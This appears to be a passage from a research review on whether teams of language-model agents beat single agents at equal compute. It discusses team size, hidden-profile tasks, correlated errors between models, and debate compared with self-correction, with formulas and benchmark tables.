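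Wang and colleagues give an average gain of 27 per cent, but more than half of it comes from the Carleson proof. The median gain, 13 per cent, describes the typical task better. The figures for 100 agents are also less certain than they look, because for each task the researchers ran only ten or eleven teams of ten and about 100 separate agents. Each figure is therefore close to the highest score in one batch.

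Some of the benefit clearly comes from communication. On 8 of the 12 tasks, a team of ten agents did better on average than the best of ten agents working separately for the same time. Wang and colleagues note that Park and colleagues had earlier made the same kind of comparison and found that a team's advantage grew when its size increased from three agents to five.

### The arithmetic of mean and spread

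A simple formula explains why several small teams can beat both alternatives. Let μ (mu) be the average score of one attempt and σ (sigma) the standard deviation, a measure of how much attempts vary. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of N independent attempts will on average score about μ + σ√(2 ln N), where ln is the natural logarithm. A budget of B agents in teams of k buys B/k attempts, so the expected best score is

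V ≈ μ + σ√(2 ln(B/k))

where μ and σ are those of a team of k.

Graph node classification, in which agents write a program that assigns the points of a network to categories, shows how this works. One agent averages 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8. A team of ten averages 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. For a budget of 100 agents, the formula gives

100 separate agents: 52.1 + 11.8 × √(2 ln 100) = 52.1 + 11.8 × 3.035 = 87.9

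ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 8.5 × √(2 ln 10) = 79.0 + 8.5 × 2.146 = 97.2

The square-root approximation puts the teams about 11 per cent ahead, but it overstates the expected best score. The exact multipliers, 2.508 and 1.539, give 81.7 for the single agent and 92.1 for the teams, a lead of 12.7 per cent. The measured scores were 81.5 and 95.1.

The separate agents get ten times as many attempts, but raising N from 10 to 100 increases the multiplier by only about one. A team can therefore make up for having fewer attempts with a modestly higher average score. On this task, the teams needed to average about 69 to match the separate agents, and they averaged 79.

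The formula predicted the right winner on 9 of the 12 tasks. It fails where scores are far from normally distributed. On advertisement placement, a few failed runs inflate the standard deviation, so the formula greatly overestimates the best separate agents. It predicts that the teams will lose by 28 per cent, but they won by 1 per cent. On the KDA program, separate agents cluster just below a speed of 12, which the formula doesn't account for, and eight of the ten teams beat the best of them.

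### Why one large team loses

A single team of 100 makes only one attempt. Since ln 1 is zero, the second term of the formula is zero, and the team's expected score is its own average. On graph node classification, that average would have to be about 92 to match what the formula predicts for ten teams of ten. The large team is also more exposed to an unlucky start, because it has no other attempts to fall back on, whereas ten small teams would still have nine.

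A large team could still win if adding members raised its average score enough. Wang and colleagues tried teams of up to 100 agents on four tasks, and the average score fell on all four as teams grew from 64 to 100. Ten teams of ten beat the team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent. On the gravity task, the team of 100 scored 27.5, below the best of 100 separate agents.

They suggest that large teams converge on one solution too early. In one team of nine, six of the eight other members resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team, since nine other teams are still exploring different solutions, but it leaves a large team with little variety in its solutions.

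The experiment doesn't isolate this cause. The largest teams produced thousands of posts, and their forum listed only the newest 100 titles and any unread ones, while members of small teams saw the full list. Some of the decline may come from poor access to earlier findings. Wang and colleagues also ran only one or two teams of 100 on each task. The best team size isn't always ten, because two teams of 50 both got the maximum score on graph node classification.

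On three tasks, Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, a single agent that assigned all the work. These teams did worse than both flat teams and separate agents. The workers had to wait for the orchestrator and could learn of each other's findings only through it.

### A longer session or a better model

Running 100 separate agents is different from giving one agent 100 times the resources. Wang and colleagues also tested whether a longer session helped a single agent on graph node classification. Its average score was 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working as a team for six hours, which takes the same resources as one agent working for twelve, averaged 57.4. But the better of two separate six-hour agents averaged 57.6, so with two agents the gain came from having a second attempt, and the forum added nothing.

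The money could also go towards a stronger model. For the price of five agents on GPT-5.6 Sol, parallel teams of the small model did better than the stronger model on four of eight tasks when Wang and colleagues charged the small model for processor time. When they charged it by the token instead, its best arrangement matched or beat the stronger model on six of the eight. The agents' work was the same in both cases, so what counts as equal spending depends on how the small model is priced.

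Teams also used more tokens than their agent-hours suggest. A team member used 1.0 to 2.2 times as many tokens as a separate agent, depending on the task, so some of the teams' lead might disappear in a comparison at equal tokens.

### A model trained to work in an organisation

The agents in these experiments generally had not been trained to work together. In *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026), the company General Reasoning trained a 120-billion-parameter model for teamwork. One agent acts as chief executive and can hire up to eight specialists, all copies of the same model. They share files and a message board.

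The organisation received one reward for its joint result, and training applied it equally to every token that any member wrote, without trying to work out who deserved the credit. Each attempt had a time limit, which started at two hours and rose to just over five, and only progress made before the limit counted. Members therefore gained by working in parallel, as long as they didn't spend too much time on messages.

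Zarov and colleagues then compared the organisation with the same model working alone. In one condition, the single agent couldn't submit an answer until it had written as many tokens as the eight-hire organisation. In a second, eight agents worked separately and another copy of the model chose one of their answers. The table gives percentage scores.

| Benchmark | One agent | Organisation, up to eight hires | One agent, same output tokens | Eight separate agents and a selector |
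|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olympiad-style proofs | 23.8 | 39.0 | 38.8 | 34.8 |
| Professional tasks (JobBench) | 21.4 | 37.0 | 33.0 | 25.2 |
| Research reports (DRACO) | 50.5 | 57.4 | 56.0 | 50.4 |
| Finding obscure facts (BrowseComp) | 19.3 | 28.0 | 20.7 | 35.8 |
| Health questions (HealthBench) | 49.4 | 50.5 | 56.4 | 48.7 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 48.3 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 49.4 |

On the proof problems, the organisation scored 15.2 points higher than a single agent, but the single agent gained 15.0 points just by thinking for longer. Across the 11 benchmarks where the organisation beat the ordinary single agent, longer thinking gave the single agent about four fifths of the organisation's total gain. This strongly supports the view that a team does better mainly because it uses more computation.

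Organisations with up to four hires scored higher still on the proofs, at 45.2 per cent, so organisation may help on that task. However, choosing the best of several sizes after seeing the results biases the comparison in favour of organisations. The single agent may also be weaker than it could have been, because four fifths of the training attempts used organisations, which produced about 90 per cent of the training tokens.

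Training seems to affect whether a team beats a single agent. Organisations of the trained model scored 3.6 points higher than its single agent on average across 16 benchmarks. Two other models scored 2.7 and 5.2 points lower in the same kind of organisation than as single agents. Zarov and colleagues caution that those models may have struggled with unfamiliar tools rather than with cooperation.

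The clearest benefit was speed. On average, the longer-thinking agent took about three times as long as the organisation, and eight separate agents with a selector took about 1.8 times as long. On each proof problem, the longer-thinking agent took 132 minutes and the organisation took 48. Zarov and colleagues calculated these times from each run's log. They assumed that an agent reads 15,000 tokens a second and writes 50, added the measured time for its tools, and counted only the longest chain of work that had to happen in order. This makes the comparison fair, but a user on a busy service might not see the same saving.

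An organisation also needs time to get started. Zarov and colleagues adapted a test from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which describes the model and its test results. They gave a single agent or an organisation between 3 and 20 minutes to research a report. The organisation did worse than the single agent only at 3 minutes, when hiring and planning took up much of its time.

On engineering and research problems that ran for up to 12 hours, organisations with two or four hired agents overtook the single agent after about 0.4 hours of derived latency, but finished only 0.7 and 1.3 points ahead, respectively. The organisation with eight finished slightly behind the single agent. The largest group also had no lasting advantage in Anthropic's tests of Opus 5.5.

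### How the task decides the outcome

The benchmark results for Avalon-M1 suggest that the best arrangement depends on the task. The organisation did best on professional tasks, where the agents could divide the work and combine the parts. Eight separate attempts did best at finding obscure facts, because one of them often succeeded and the selector could recognise the answer. On health questions, there was little work to divide, and the single agent did best by thinking for longer.

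On command-line tasks, both the organisation and the longer-thinking agent did worse than one ordinary attempt. A sequence of commands is hard to divide among agents because each step depends on the state the last one left. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the longer-thinking agent worked alone and didn't have to divide anything.

An earlier study, *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), found that the effects of coordination ranged from large gains to large losses, depending on the task. According to Tran and Kiela's summary of the study, the benefits at equal computation came mainly with weaker models and harder tasks, and they shrank or reversed as models improved.

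Wang and colleagues found something similar when they repeated eight of their tasks with a stronger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Teams still led on three tasks and tied with separate agents on three others. On the browser task, separate agents led until both reached the maximum score. On the Carleson proof, where teams of the weaker model had their biggest win, separate agents were about one point ahead. If this pattern is general, fewer of the current tasks will need a team as models improve, but harder new tasks may need one.

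### What would settle the question

A decisive experiment would use the same model for the team and the single agent, test both at several budgets, and report tokens, money and elapsed time for every run. The single agent should be free to use its budget however suits the task, including long thinking, repeated attempts and notes kept over many days. Designers should also fix the team's size and layout before the final test, so that they don't compare the best of ten teams with the only single agent they tried.

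The most informative tasks would be those that one agent fails at any budget. If the single agent's score has levelled off well below the team's, the team has done something that one agent couldn't do with more computation. But the team may only have reached its score sooner if the single agent was still improving when the experiment stopped.

The Carleson proof looks like such a task for the smaller model. The best of ten separate agents scored 12.2, the best of 50 scored 17.7 and the best of 100 scored 19.0, while one team of ten averaged 23.2. But the score is the percentage of gaps filled, and a gap stays filled once its proof is done. An average agent fills 3.5 per cent of the gaps in 12 hours. If ten agents filled different gaps, a program that merged their files could reach about 35 per cent without any agent reading a message. One agent working for 120 hours might also reach 35 per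 cent if it kept making progress. Wang and colleagues tested neither, though both would take much less compute than a team of 100. If the merged files or the single agent scored 23, the forum would have saved only time or some copying. If both stayed near 12, the agents' exchanges would have produced proofs that the same amount of work couldn't produce without them.

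## Does a network use facts that no single agent holds?

In most of the matched-budget tests, a single agent could see everything the team could. A network is more obviously useful when no single agent can see everything, either because the material exceeds one context window or because each agent has its own sources. The network then holds more information than any one member, but its answer may still depend only on what every member already knew.

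### Facts that mislead when divided

Psychologists study this problem with the hidden-profile task, in which a group can find the right answer only by combining facts that different members hold. Suppose three agents must choose between two job candidates, Ana and Ben, using five equally important facts.

| Fact | Favours | Known to |
|---|---|---|
| Ben has managed a larger team | Ben | All three agents |
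| Ben interviewed well | Ben | All three agents |
| Ana speaks the clients' language | Ana | Agent 1 |
| Ana cut costs in her last job | Ana | Agent 2 |
| Ana's former staff praise her | Ana | Agent 3 |

Each agent knows two facts in favour of Ben and one in favour of Ana, so all three prefer Ben, although the full list favours Ana by three to two. The agents vote unanimously for Ben, and averaging their probabilities doesn't help because they all lean the same way. To choose Ana, they have to exchange their facts rather than just their conclusions. This is harder than finding the bagged salad because each agent's facts favour the wrong answer, whereas each batch of interviews contained a weak hint of the right one.

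Discussion often fails to bring out a fact that only one agent knows, because a fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. If each agent mentions any fact it knows with probability p, the chance that somebody mentions a fact known to n agents is 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as for best-of-N. With p = 0.3, a fact that all three agents know comes up 66 per cent of the time, and a fact that only one of them knows comes up 30 per cent of the time. All three agents end up preferring Ana only if the three facts about her, each known to one agent, all come up. The probability of that is 0.3³, or under 3 per cent. In a group of seven, a fact that everybody knows comes up 92 per cent of the time, but a fact known to one agent still comes up only 30 per cent of the time.

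The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced the task in 1985. Groups of students read about candidates for student body president and then chose one. When the researchers divided the best candidate's advantages among the members, most groups chose somebody else, and their discussions didn't bring out enough of the missing facts. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu and colleagues found that groups with divided facts were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups whose members knew everything.

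### Language models on the same task

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for agents. In one task, four agents choose where to send people in an evacuation. All four know that West City, across a bridge, has hotels with supplies, and that East Town, through a tunnel, has shelter and volunteers. They also know that North Hill has only a school without privacy, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to it.

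One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out the bridge, but together they suggest that it will flood. A third agent knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel, and the fourth knows that a massive fire has stopped the truck. That leaves North Hill, which still has a driveway. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

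Across 15 models from four companies, groups whose members each held only some of the facts chose correctly 30.1 per cent of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The table also shows results for the best-performing model and for human groups that Li, Naito and Shirado tested on three of the tasks.

| Who decided | Divided facts, before discussion | Divided facts, after discussion | All the facts, no discussion |
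|---|---|---|---|
| People, three tasks | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1, the same three tasks | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 65 tasks | 21.7% | 67.1% | 98.1% |

Discussion closed 54 per cent of the performance gap between divided and complete information for people, 31 per cent for GPT-4.1, and 59 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro on its larger set of tasks. Agents evidently share this human problem, though the best model handled it about as well as people did. A model's skill with complete information didn't reliably predict how well its groups did. Versions of GPT-5 were good at the tasks alone, but in groups they were hardly better than the much smaller GPT-4.1 Mini. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

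The 30.1 per cent also does not estimate how often teams fail in ordinary work, because the researchers selected tasks in which partial information misleads. GPT-4.1 wrote 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 that GPT-4.1 agents solved at least 80 per cent of the time with all the facts and at most 20 per cent of the time with only their own share. In most real problems, some shares of the evidence will point the right way.

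*Consilience* (2026), a later proposal for controlling how agents communicate on such tasks, starts from the observation that adding agents or rounds doesn't guarantee better reasoning. In HiddenBench, GPT-4.1 scored 10.8 per cent after five rounds, 23.3 after 15 and 13.3 after 20, though the scores varied too much to establish the final drop. Talking added 35 percentage points for groups of three, 25 for groups of four, 6 for groups of five, 20 for groups of six and less than one for groups of seven. Each size had its own tasks, with just five tasks for each size above four, so it is unclear how much of the overall decline came from size itself.

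### Where the facts get lost

A fact can fail to affect a group's decision because the agent that holds it never sends it, the others ignore it, or they combine it badly with what they know. Li, Naito and Shirado tried to tell these causes apart on 18 tasks. In one condition, each agent had to put everything it knew into its first message. In another, a "secretary" agent summarised what the agents had disclosed after each round. They also tried a short protocol in which, for two rounds, each agent gave one or two relevant facts and a reason the leading option might be wrong. All the agents then summed up the evidence and voted.

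| Condition | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Secretary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Short protocol | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent discloses everything first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The scores under full disclosure show that these two models combine the facts well once they have them. Combining facts badly is a bigger problem for weaker models, since the lowest-scoring of the 15 reached only 43.5 per cent when given all the facts. Li, Naito and Shirado conclude that the agents fail at bringing facts out, not at reasoning about them.

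This fits GPT-4.1 better than Gemini 2.5 Flash. The secretary only repeated what agents had already said, yet it raised Gemini's score by 54 points. Gemini's agents had probably often shared the deciding facts without the others using them, unless the summaries also prompted agents to disclose more. Full disclosure doesn't settle whether facts were withheld or ignored, because agents see every fact before any of them has argued for an option. That prevents an agent from withholding a fact and also prevents the group from ignoring one that arrives late. The size of the improvements is uncertain too, since Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 55.0 per cent on the full benchmark but only 17.3 per cent in ordinary discussion here.

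The transcripts contain both kinds of failure and some successes. Agents on weaker models settled on a choice before anyone had mentioned the truck or the fire, with remarks like "I agree—let's choose East Town". Agents on stronger models noticed new information ("Your point about the dam is new to me") and asked for more. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1's agents that their information differed raised their score from 23.3 to 36.7 per cent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 per cent.

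Sharing everything is practical when each agent holds one private fact. The medicines regulator's 500 agents hold far too much to share it all, so they have to choose what to send. An agent with a single report of a tremor can't easily tell that the report matters.

This kind of selection also goes wrong in practical work. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Aware Dynamic Multi-Agent Collaboration for Long-Horizon Tasks*, examined six multi-agent designs on 45 command-line tasks, using another language model to judge each step. Between 4 and 30 per cent of messages were irrelevant to the agent that received them, and the share was highest in the designs that compressed messages most. Agents in these designs also strayed from the task two to five times as often as a single agent, nearly always by repeating something an agent had already tried. Newly started agents made up to 2.3 times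 as many tool errors in their first two steps as they did later. Shen and colleagues attribute this to missing background, though an agent in an unfamiliar environment might make more early errors even with a full briefing.

They also found that a single agent's history soon fills with material it doesn't need for its current step, which is a reason to divide the work. During a task, the share of earlier steps that were relevant to the current one fell from 33 to 14 per cent. Separate context windows can keep irrelevant material away from each agent, but somebody then has to decide what information to pass between them.

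### Two million agents on a social network

In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) asked whether a network's size alone produces collective intelligence. They studied MoltBook, a social network on which more than two million agents post, comment and vote. The agents have no common task and don't have to read each other's posts. The researchers added probing agents that looked like ordinary members. These agents posted problems with known answers and didn't steer the discussion that followed.

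The problems tested three abilities. To test joint reasoning, the probing agents posted questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions in many subjects. To test combining information, they posted school arithmetic problems and put the necessary numbers in separate comments. One post asked for Ara's total basketball score over four years, and other probing agents commented that she played 40 games a year and scored 21 points a game. To test basic interaction, they posted a number and a rule, such as counting up in twos, and the next agent only had to continue the sequence.

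| Ability tested | Posts | Posts without an outside comment | Result where agents commented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint reasoning | 2,158 | 98.4% | A correct comment on 4 of 35 questions |
| Combining information | 103 | 90.3% | 11 of 12 attempts correct |
| Basic interaction | 50 | 70% | 6 of 17 comments continued the count |

Answering alone, GPT-5.2 got 7.0 per cent of the exam questions right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 15.7 per cent. On MoltBook, at least one comment was correct on 0.19 per cent of the questions, and the discussion as a whole reached the right answer on 0.14 per cent. Most of this difference comes from posts that drew no comments. On the 35 questions that did draw comments, MoltBook agents produced four correct answers, GPT-5.2 five and Claude Sonnet 4.6 seven, but 35 questions are too few to rank them.

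A judging model classed 76.5 per cent of the comments as superficial or irrelevant, and agents often praised a question instead of trying to answer it. Li, Li and colleagues then removed the comments that gave explicit answers and showed the remaining discussion to nine models. Three scored higher with it than without it, one scored the same and five scored lower. No score changed by more than four questions out of 35.

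The arithmetic posts show a different failure from the one in HiddenBench. The researchers' probing agents had already made every necessary fact public, and the agents that tried to solve the problem nearly always combined the facts correctly, but few agents took part. Conversations across the rest of the platform were also limited, rarely going beyond a single round of replies, even under popular posts.

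The test is good evidence that a large population of agents doesn't become a collective intelligence just by sharing a website. It is much weaker evidence about how well a large team would do on an assigned problem. The exam questions drew 111 comments, so at most 111 of the two million agents commented on them. A comparison with a human social network would also help, since exam questions from strangers might go unanswered there too.

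### Dividing a search

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a case where dividing information works. An orchestrator plans the research, starts several agents that search in parallel, reads what they return and decides whether it needs more. With Claude Opus 4 as the orchestrator and Claude Sonnet 4 as the workers, the system did 90.2 per cent better than a single Claude Opus 4 agent on Anthropic's internal research test. When asked to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index, the system divided the search among its agents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

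The system clearly used more facts than any single worker had found. But combining them was easy, because knowing who sits on one company's board doesn't change what anyone should conclude about another company. The orchestrator had also asked for the board members' names, so no worker had to guess whether they were worth reporting.

The comparison behind the 90.2 per cent figure didn't give both systems the same token budget. Anthropic reports that single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as a chat, so a typical team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a separate test of finding obscure facts online, token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 per cent.

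Anthropic itself says that such systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". This supports the view that extra agents help mostly by adding computation, although the 80 per cent is a correlation and was measured on a different test from the gain. Zarov and colleagues' results on BrowseComp are more mixed, since their organisation of agents beat one agent that wrote as many tokens but lost to eight separate agents.

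Even this kind of division needs careful instructions. When Anthropic's orchestrator asked for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one worker studied the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The company found that each worker needs an objective, a format for its answer, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to its task. It considers the design a poor fit for work in which all agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it says includes most programming.

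### Inheriting devices without talking

In 2026, Pal, Wang and Buehler at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested whether agents can use the things they build to pass on what they learn. Their SwarmWorld experiment put 200 agents on a simulated map with materials such as chitin, cellulose and algae. According to the Vietnamese news site Soha, the agents all started equal and had no assigned roles. They had to gather materials, build devices, and write control programs that would help the environment withstand drought, pollution and storms.

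The experiment compared four conditions:

- Full culture: agents shared one world and could talk, publish notes, teach, trade and modify each other's programs.
- No communication: agents couldn't exchange messages, notes, lessons or goods, but they could still examine devices and copy their programs.
- No explicit culture: agents also couldn't copy programs or inherit skills, and saw only physical changes, such as a new machine or a shrinking supply of material.
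- Isolated search: 100 agents worked in 100 separate worlds, and the researchers took the best result on each measure.

Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) reports that most reuse of technology began with agents observing devices rather than with conversation. In one case, an agent built a chitin device that switched on at a humidity of 0.35. Another agent copied its program, raised the threshold to 0.50 and installed it in a new device to compare the two. The builder never had to decide what was worth telling others, because the device stayed where it was and later agents could inspect it. Biologists call this kind of coordination stigmergy, and ants do it when they follow a trail that other ants have left.

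For the final test, the researchers removed all the agents and exposed the devices to new disasters. The shared world without explicit culture scored 0.0446 on keeping services running, about 25 per cent more than the best isolated world, which scored 0.0356.

Agents in the winning condition couldn't talk to each other or copy each other's programs, so inherited code can't explain its lead. One likely reason is that a shared world accumulates devices from many agents, while each isolated world contains the work of only one. Combining the devices from the isolated worlds on one map would show how much of the lead comes from this. Isolated search remained competitive for the best single device. The paper calls the result "a bounded form of swarm advantage", as quoted by the education researcher Stephen Downes.

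Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, studied an even simpler case, in which three agents kept nothing in their context windows between turns. The agents could send messages and edit a shared text store that steadily decayed. They began to cooperate, managed the store, and kept coherent narratives going for longer than any piece of text survived. This shows that a group can preserve information that no member retains, though not that it makes better decisions as a result.

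Agents that share a world and a goal can still fail to achieve that goal. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* reports on 50 agents that had three hours to build a civilisation in the video game. The colony never thrived, and four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal.

### Why division works in some tasks

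In Anthropic's system, the orchestrator asks for specific facts and reads every reply. In SwarmWorld, a device stays on the map for other agents to find. Both arrangements make information likely to reach an agent that can use it. MoltBook has no such arrangement, and in HiddenBench each agent has to work out for itself that it knows something the others don't.

The partial results are also useful on their own. A list of one company's directors is correct whatever the other workers find, and a working device helps even if its neighbours fail. In the evacuation task, by contrast, the height of the river means little without the news about the dam, and the facts everyone knows favour the wrong destinations. SwarmWorld's agents could also see how a device performed before they copied it, whereas a HiddenBench group gets no feedback before it decides.

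The regulator's problem has features of both. Each report of a tremor supports the right conclusion, unlike the facts about Ben, but nobody has asked for such reports, and one report means little on its own.

### A test that would separate the causes

Researchers could plant a pattern like the tremor in a collection of reports too large for one context window, then ask agents to find any unexpected side effect. One agent would read the reports in portions and keep notes, while a team given the same number of tokens would divide the reports among its members. A second team would work the same way, except that a program would forward every planted fact to all its members. Because the researchers would know where the planted facts are, they could check whether the agent that read each fact sent it to others, whether those agents opened the message, and whether the final answer used the fact.

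If the team with forwarding succeeded and the ordinary team failed, poor communication would be the cause. If both failed, the agents would be combining the facts badly. If the ordinary team beat the single agent, it would have used divided information better than one agent could with its notes. Researchers should run the same tasks at every team size, which HiddenBench didn't do, and include versions in which each share of the reports suggests a wrong cause.

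The same set-up could test remedies one at a time. *BASIS* (2026) does this with HiddenBench's 65 tasks, keeping the facts, the number of agents and the discussion schedule the same and changing only an instruction that asks each agent to consider what the others may know or lack.

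## Do groups of agents correct mistakes or spread them?

If one of the regulator's agents posts that a tremor is a normal sign of ageing, the other 499 can correct it or adopt the same view. Which they do depends partly on how many of them would have made the same mistake alone.

### How often models share a mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with answers from 71 models to 14,042 four-option questions, the rate was 60 per cent. Models that chose randomly among the three wrong options would match 33 per cent of the time. In a second collection, of 349 models, the rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

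Pairs of models from the same company gave matching wrong answers more often, by about 2 percentage points on Helm and 7 in the second collection. In the second collection, a shared base architecture added another 8 points. More accurate models shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. A model's brand is also a poor guide to whether its mistakes are independent of another model's. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

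Comparing these rates with random choice overstates how much the models have in common. As *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) points out, raw agreement also depends on how tempting each wrong option is. If nearly everyone who misses a question picks the same wrong option, two unrelated models that miss it will agree too. The reason for the agreement makes little difference to a vote, because the wrong votes go to the same option either way. But it affects the remedy, since adding a differently trained model may not help with a question that misleads everybody.

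In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, although at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. Shared mistakes affected the vote, as models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent of questions, but someone who doesn't know in advance which model is best might still prefer the vote.

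Kim, Garg and their co-authors also simulated up to 20 employers who each interviewed the top quarter of applicants, as ranked by a randomly chosen language model. With 20 employers, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with the 0.3 per cent expected if the rankings were unrelated. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom good independent judges would also have rejected, so shared mistakes explain only part of the difference.

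### A law for effective team size

The formula for the effective number of agents takes the correlation between agents as given. Bertalanič and Fortuna let it change with the size of the team, N:

ρ = c × N^(−β)

effective number = N / (1 + c(N − 1)N^(−β))

The parameter c describes how alike the agents are, and β describes how quickly the correlation falls as the team grows. If β is 0, the effective number of agents can't rise above 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but more and more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it grows in proportion to the team's size.

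A designer can estimate both parameters from a small pilot. Bertalanič and Fortuna ran teams of two, three and five agents, measured how varied their answers were, and chose the c and β that fitted best. They then predicted the results for teams of 7 to 30, with an average error of 5.5 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B, and 5.8 and 11.9 per cent for two other small models. For those two, fixing β at 0 worked almost as well, with errors of 6.6 and 14.1 per cent.

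The table gives their estimates for Qwen2.5-7B after debate and for teams that mixed it with Llama and Ministral models. β was close to 0 in all six cases, so the effective number has a ceiling.

| Questions | c, copies of one model | Ceiling | c, three model families | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (MMLU-Hard) | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.54 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) | 0.57 | 1.8 | 0.35 | 2.9 |
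| Graduate science (GPQA) | 0.81 | 1.2 | 0.56 | 1.8 |

Mixing model families was the only change tested that raised the ceiling on all three sets of questions, but a mixed team of any size still counts as fewer than three independent agents.

These ceilings measure how varied the answers are, which isn't quite the same as how much independent evidence they provide. Agents that are each right 99 per cent of the time nearly always give the same answer, so they count as about one agent even if their rare mistakes are unrelated. Five copies of Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, counted as 1.02 agents after a debate. This may be partly because the model alone was right on 87 per cent of the multiple-choice questions.

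Varied answers can also make agents look more independent than they are. When 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B worked on the arithmetic problems without seeing each other's answers, β was about 0.25 and they counted as roughly six agents. But agents that get a sum wrong can write many different wrong numbers, which can raise that count. When Bertalanič and Fortuna measured only whether the agents were right or wrong together, the effective number had a ceiling here too.

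The law takes its name from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French engineer who found that people pulling a rope together each pulled less hard as the group grew. People in such groups put in less effort or pull at different times. Groups of agents lose effective size because the agents repeat each other's work, even though each works at full effort.

### Debate compared with a second look

Agents in a debate both reconsider their own answers and see those of others. Bertalanič and Fortuna used two controls to separate these effects. In one, an agent received its own earlier answer as if it came from a peer. In the other, it received answers to unrelated questions, matched in length to real ones.

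On the arithmetic problems, single answers were right about 10 per cent of the time. Teams whose agents reconsidered their own answers gained 18.2 percentage points, and debating teams gained 16.4. On all three sets of questions, debate and self-correction differed by less than five points. Agents that saw unrelated answers gave replies about as varied as those of agents that corrected themselves. For these teams of identical small models, most of the apparent benefit of debate came from trying again.

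Debate corrected individual agents. On the arithmetic problems, switches from wrong to right exceeded switches from right to wrong by eight percentage points. But debate also made the agents more alike, so the team did no better, and it used 10 to 45 times as many input tokens per effective agent. Reading more peers and holding more rounds had similar effects on agreement. For example, agents ended up roughly equally alike whether they read four peers in one round or two peers in each of two rounds, though single rounds fitted this pattern less well.

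Wunderlich and colleagues found that debate did slightly better than voting with a larger model, so the result may not apply to every team. It does show that an experiment needs a control in which agents revise their answers without seeing other agents' answers.

### Replaying 100 human discussions

The psychologist Peter Wason designed a card puzzle in the 1960s that most people get wrong. Every card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. In one version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and people have to say which cards they must turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other.

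The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K is irrelevant, and the 4 can't break the rule whatever is behind it, though many people choose it.

*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) uses records of people who answered a reasoning puzzle alone, discussed it in a group chat and answered again. Shao replayed 100 of these groups with one agent for each person. Each agent started with that person's first answer but did not see the human discussion. Most runs used a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, in either chat mode or reasoning mode.

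How often the human groups agreed depends on how one counts silent members. About a fifth of the participants never posted, but the records keep their last selection. If four members talk their way to the same answer but a silent member's last selection differs, the group counts as divided.

| Scoring rule for the human groups | Groups | Full agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's last recorded selection | 100 | 24.0% |
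| Only groups in which everyone posted | 45 | 51.1% |
| Only answers that people submitted | 98 | 52.0% |
| Only members who posted | 100 | 57.0% |

Agents almost never stayed silent, so the fairest comparison uses the 45 groups in which every person posted. The agent replicas of these groups agreed fully 85.2 per cent of the time in chat mode and 95.6 per cent in reasoning mode. The comparison is still imperfect because every agent had to give a final answer, but using only submitted answers gave almost the same gaps between agents and people, about 34 and 44 percentage points.

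Shao also made a disguised version of the puzzle, in case the model had memorised the famous answer. This version replaced the letters and numbers with the words maple, birch, lantern and candle but kept the logic. The next table covers all 100 groups and uses the strictest human scoring rule.

| Groups | Agreed on the right cards | Agreed on wrong cards | Share of agreements that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
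| People | 11.0% | 13.0% | 46% |
| Chat mode | 54.0% | 32.0% | 63% |
| Reasoning mode | 84.0% | 12.0% | 88% |
| Chat mode, disguised | 36.7% | 43.3% | 46% |
| Reasoning mode, disguised | 24.7% | 74.0% | 25% |

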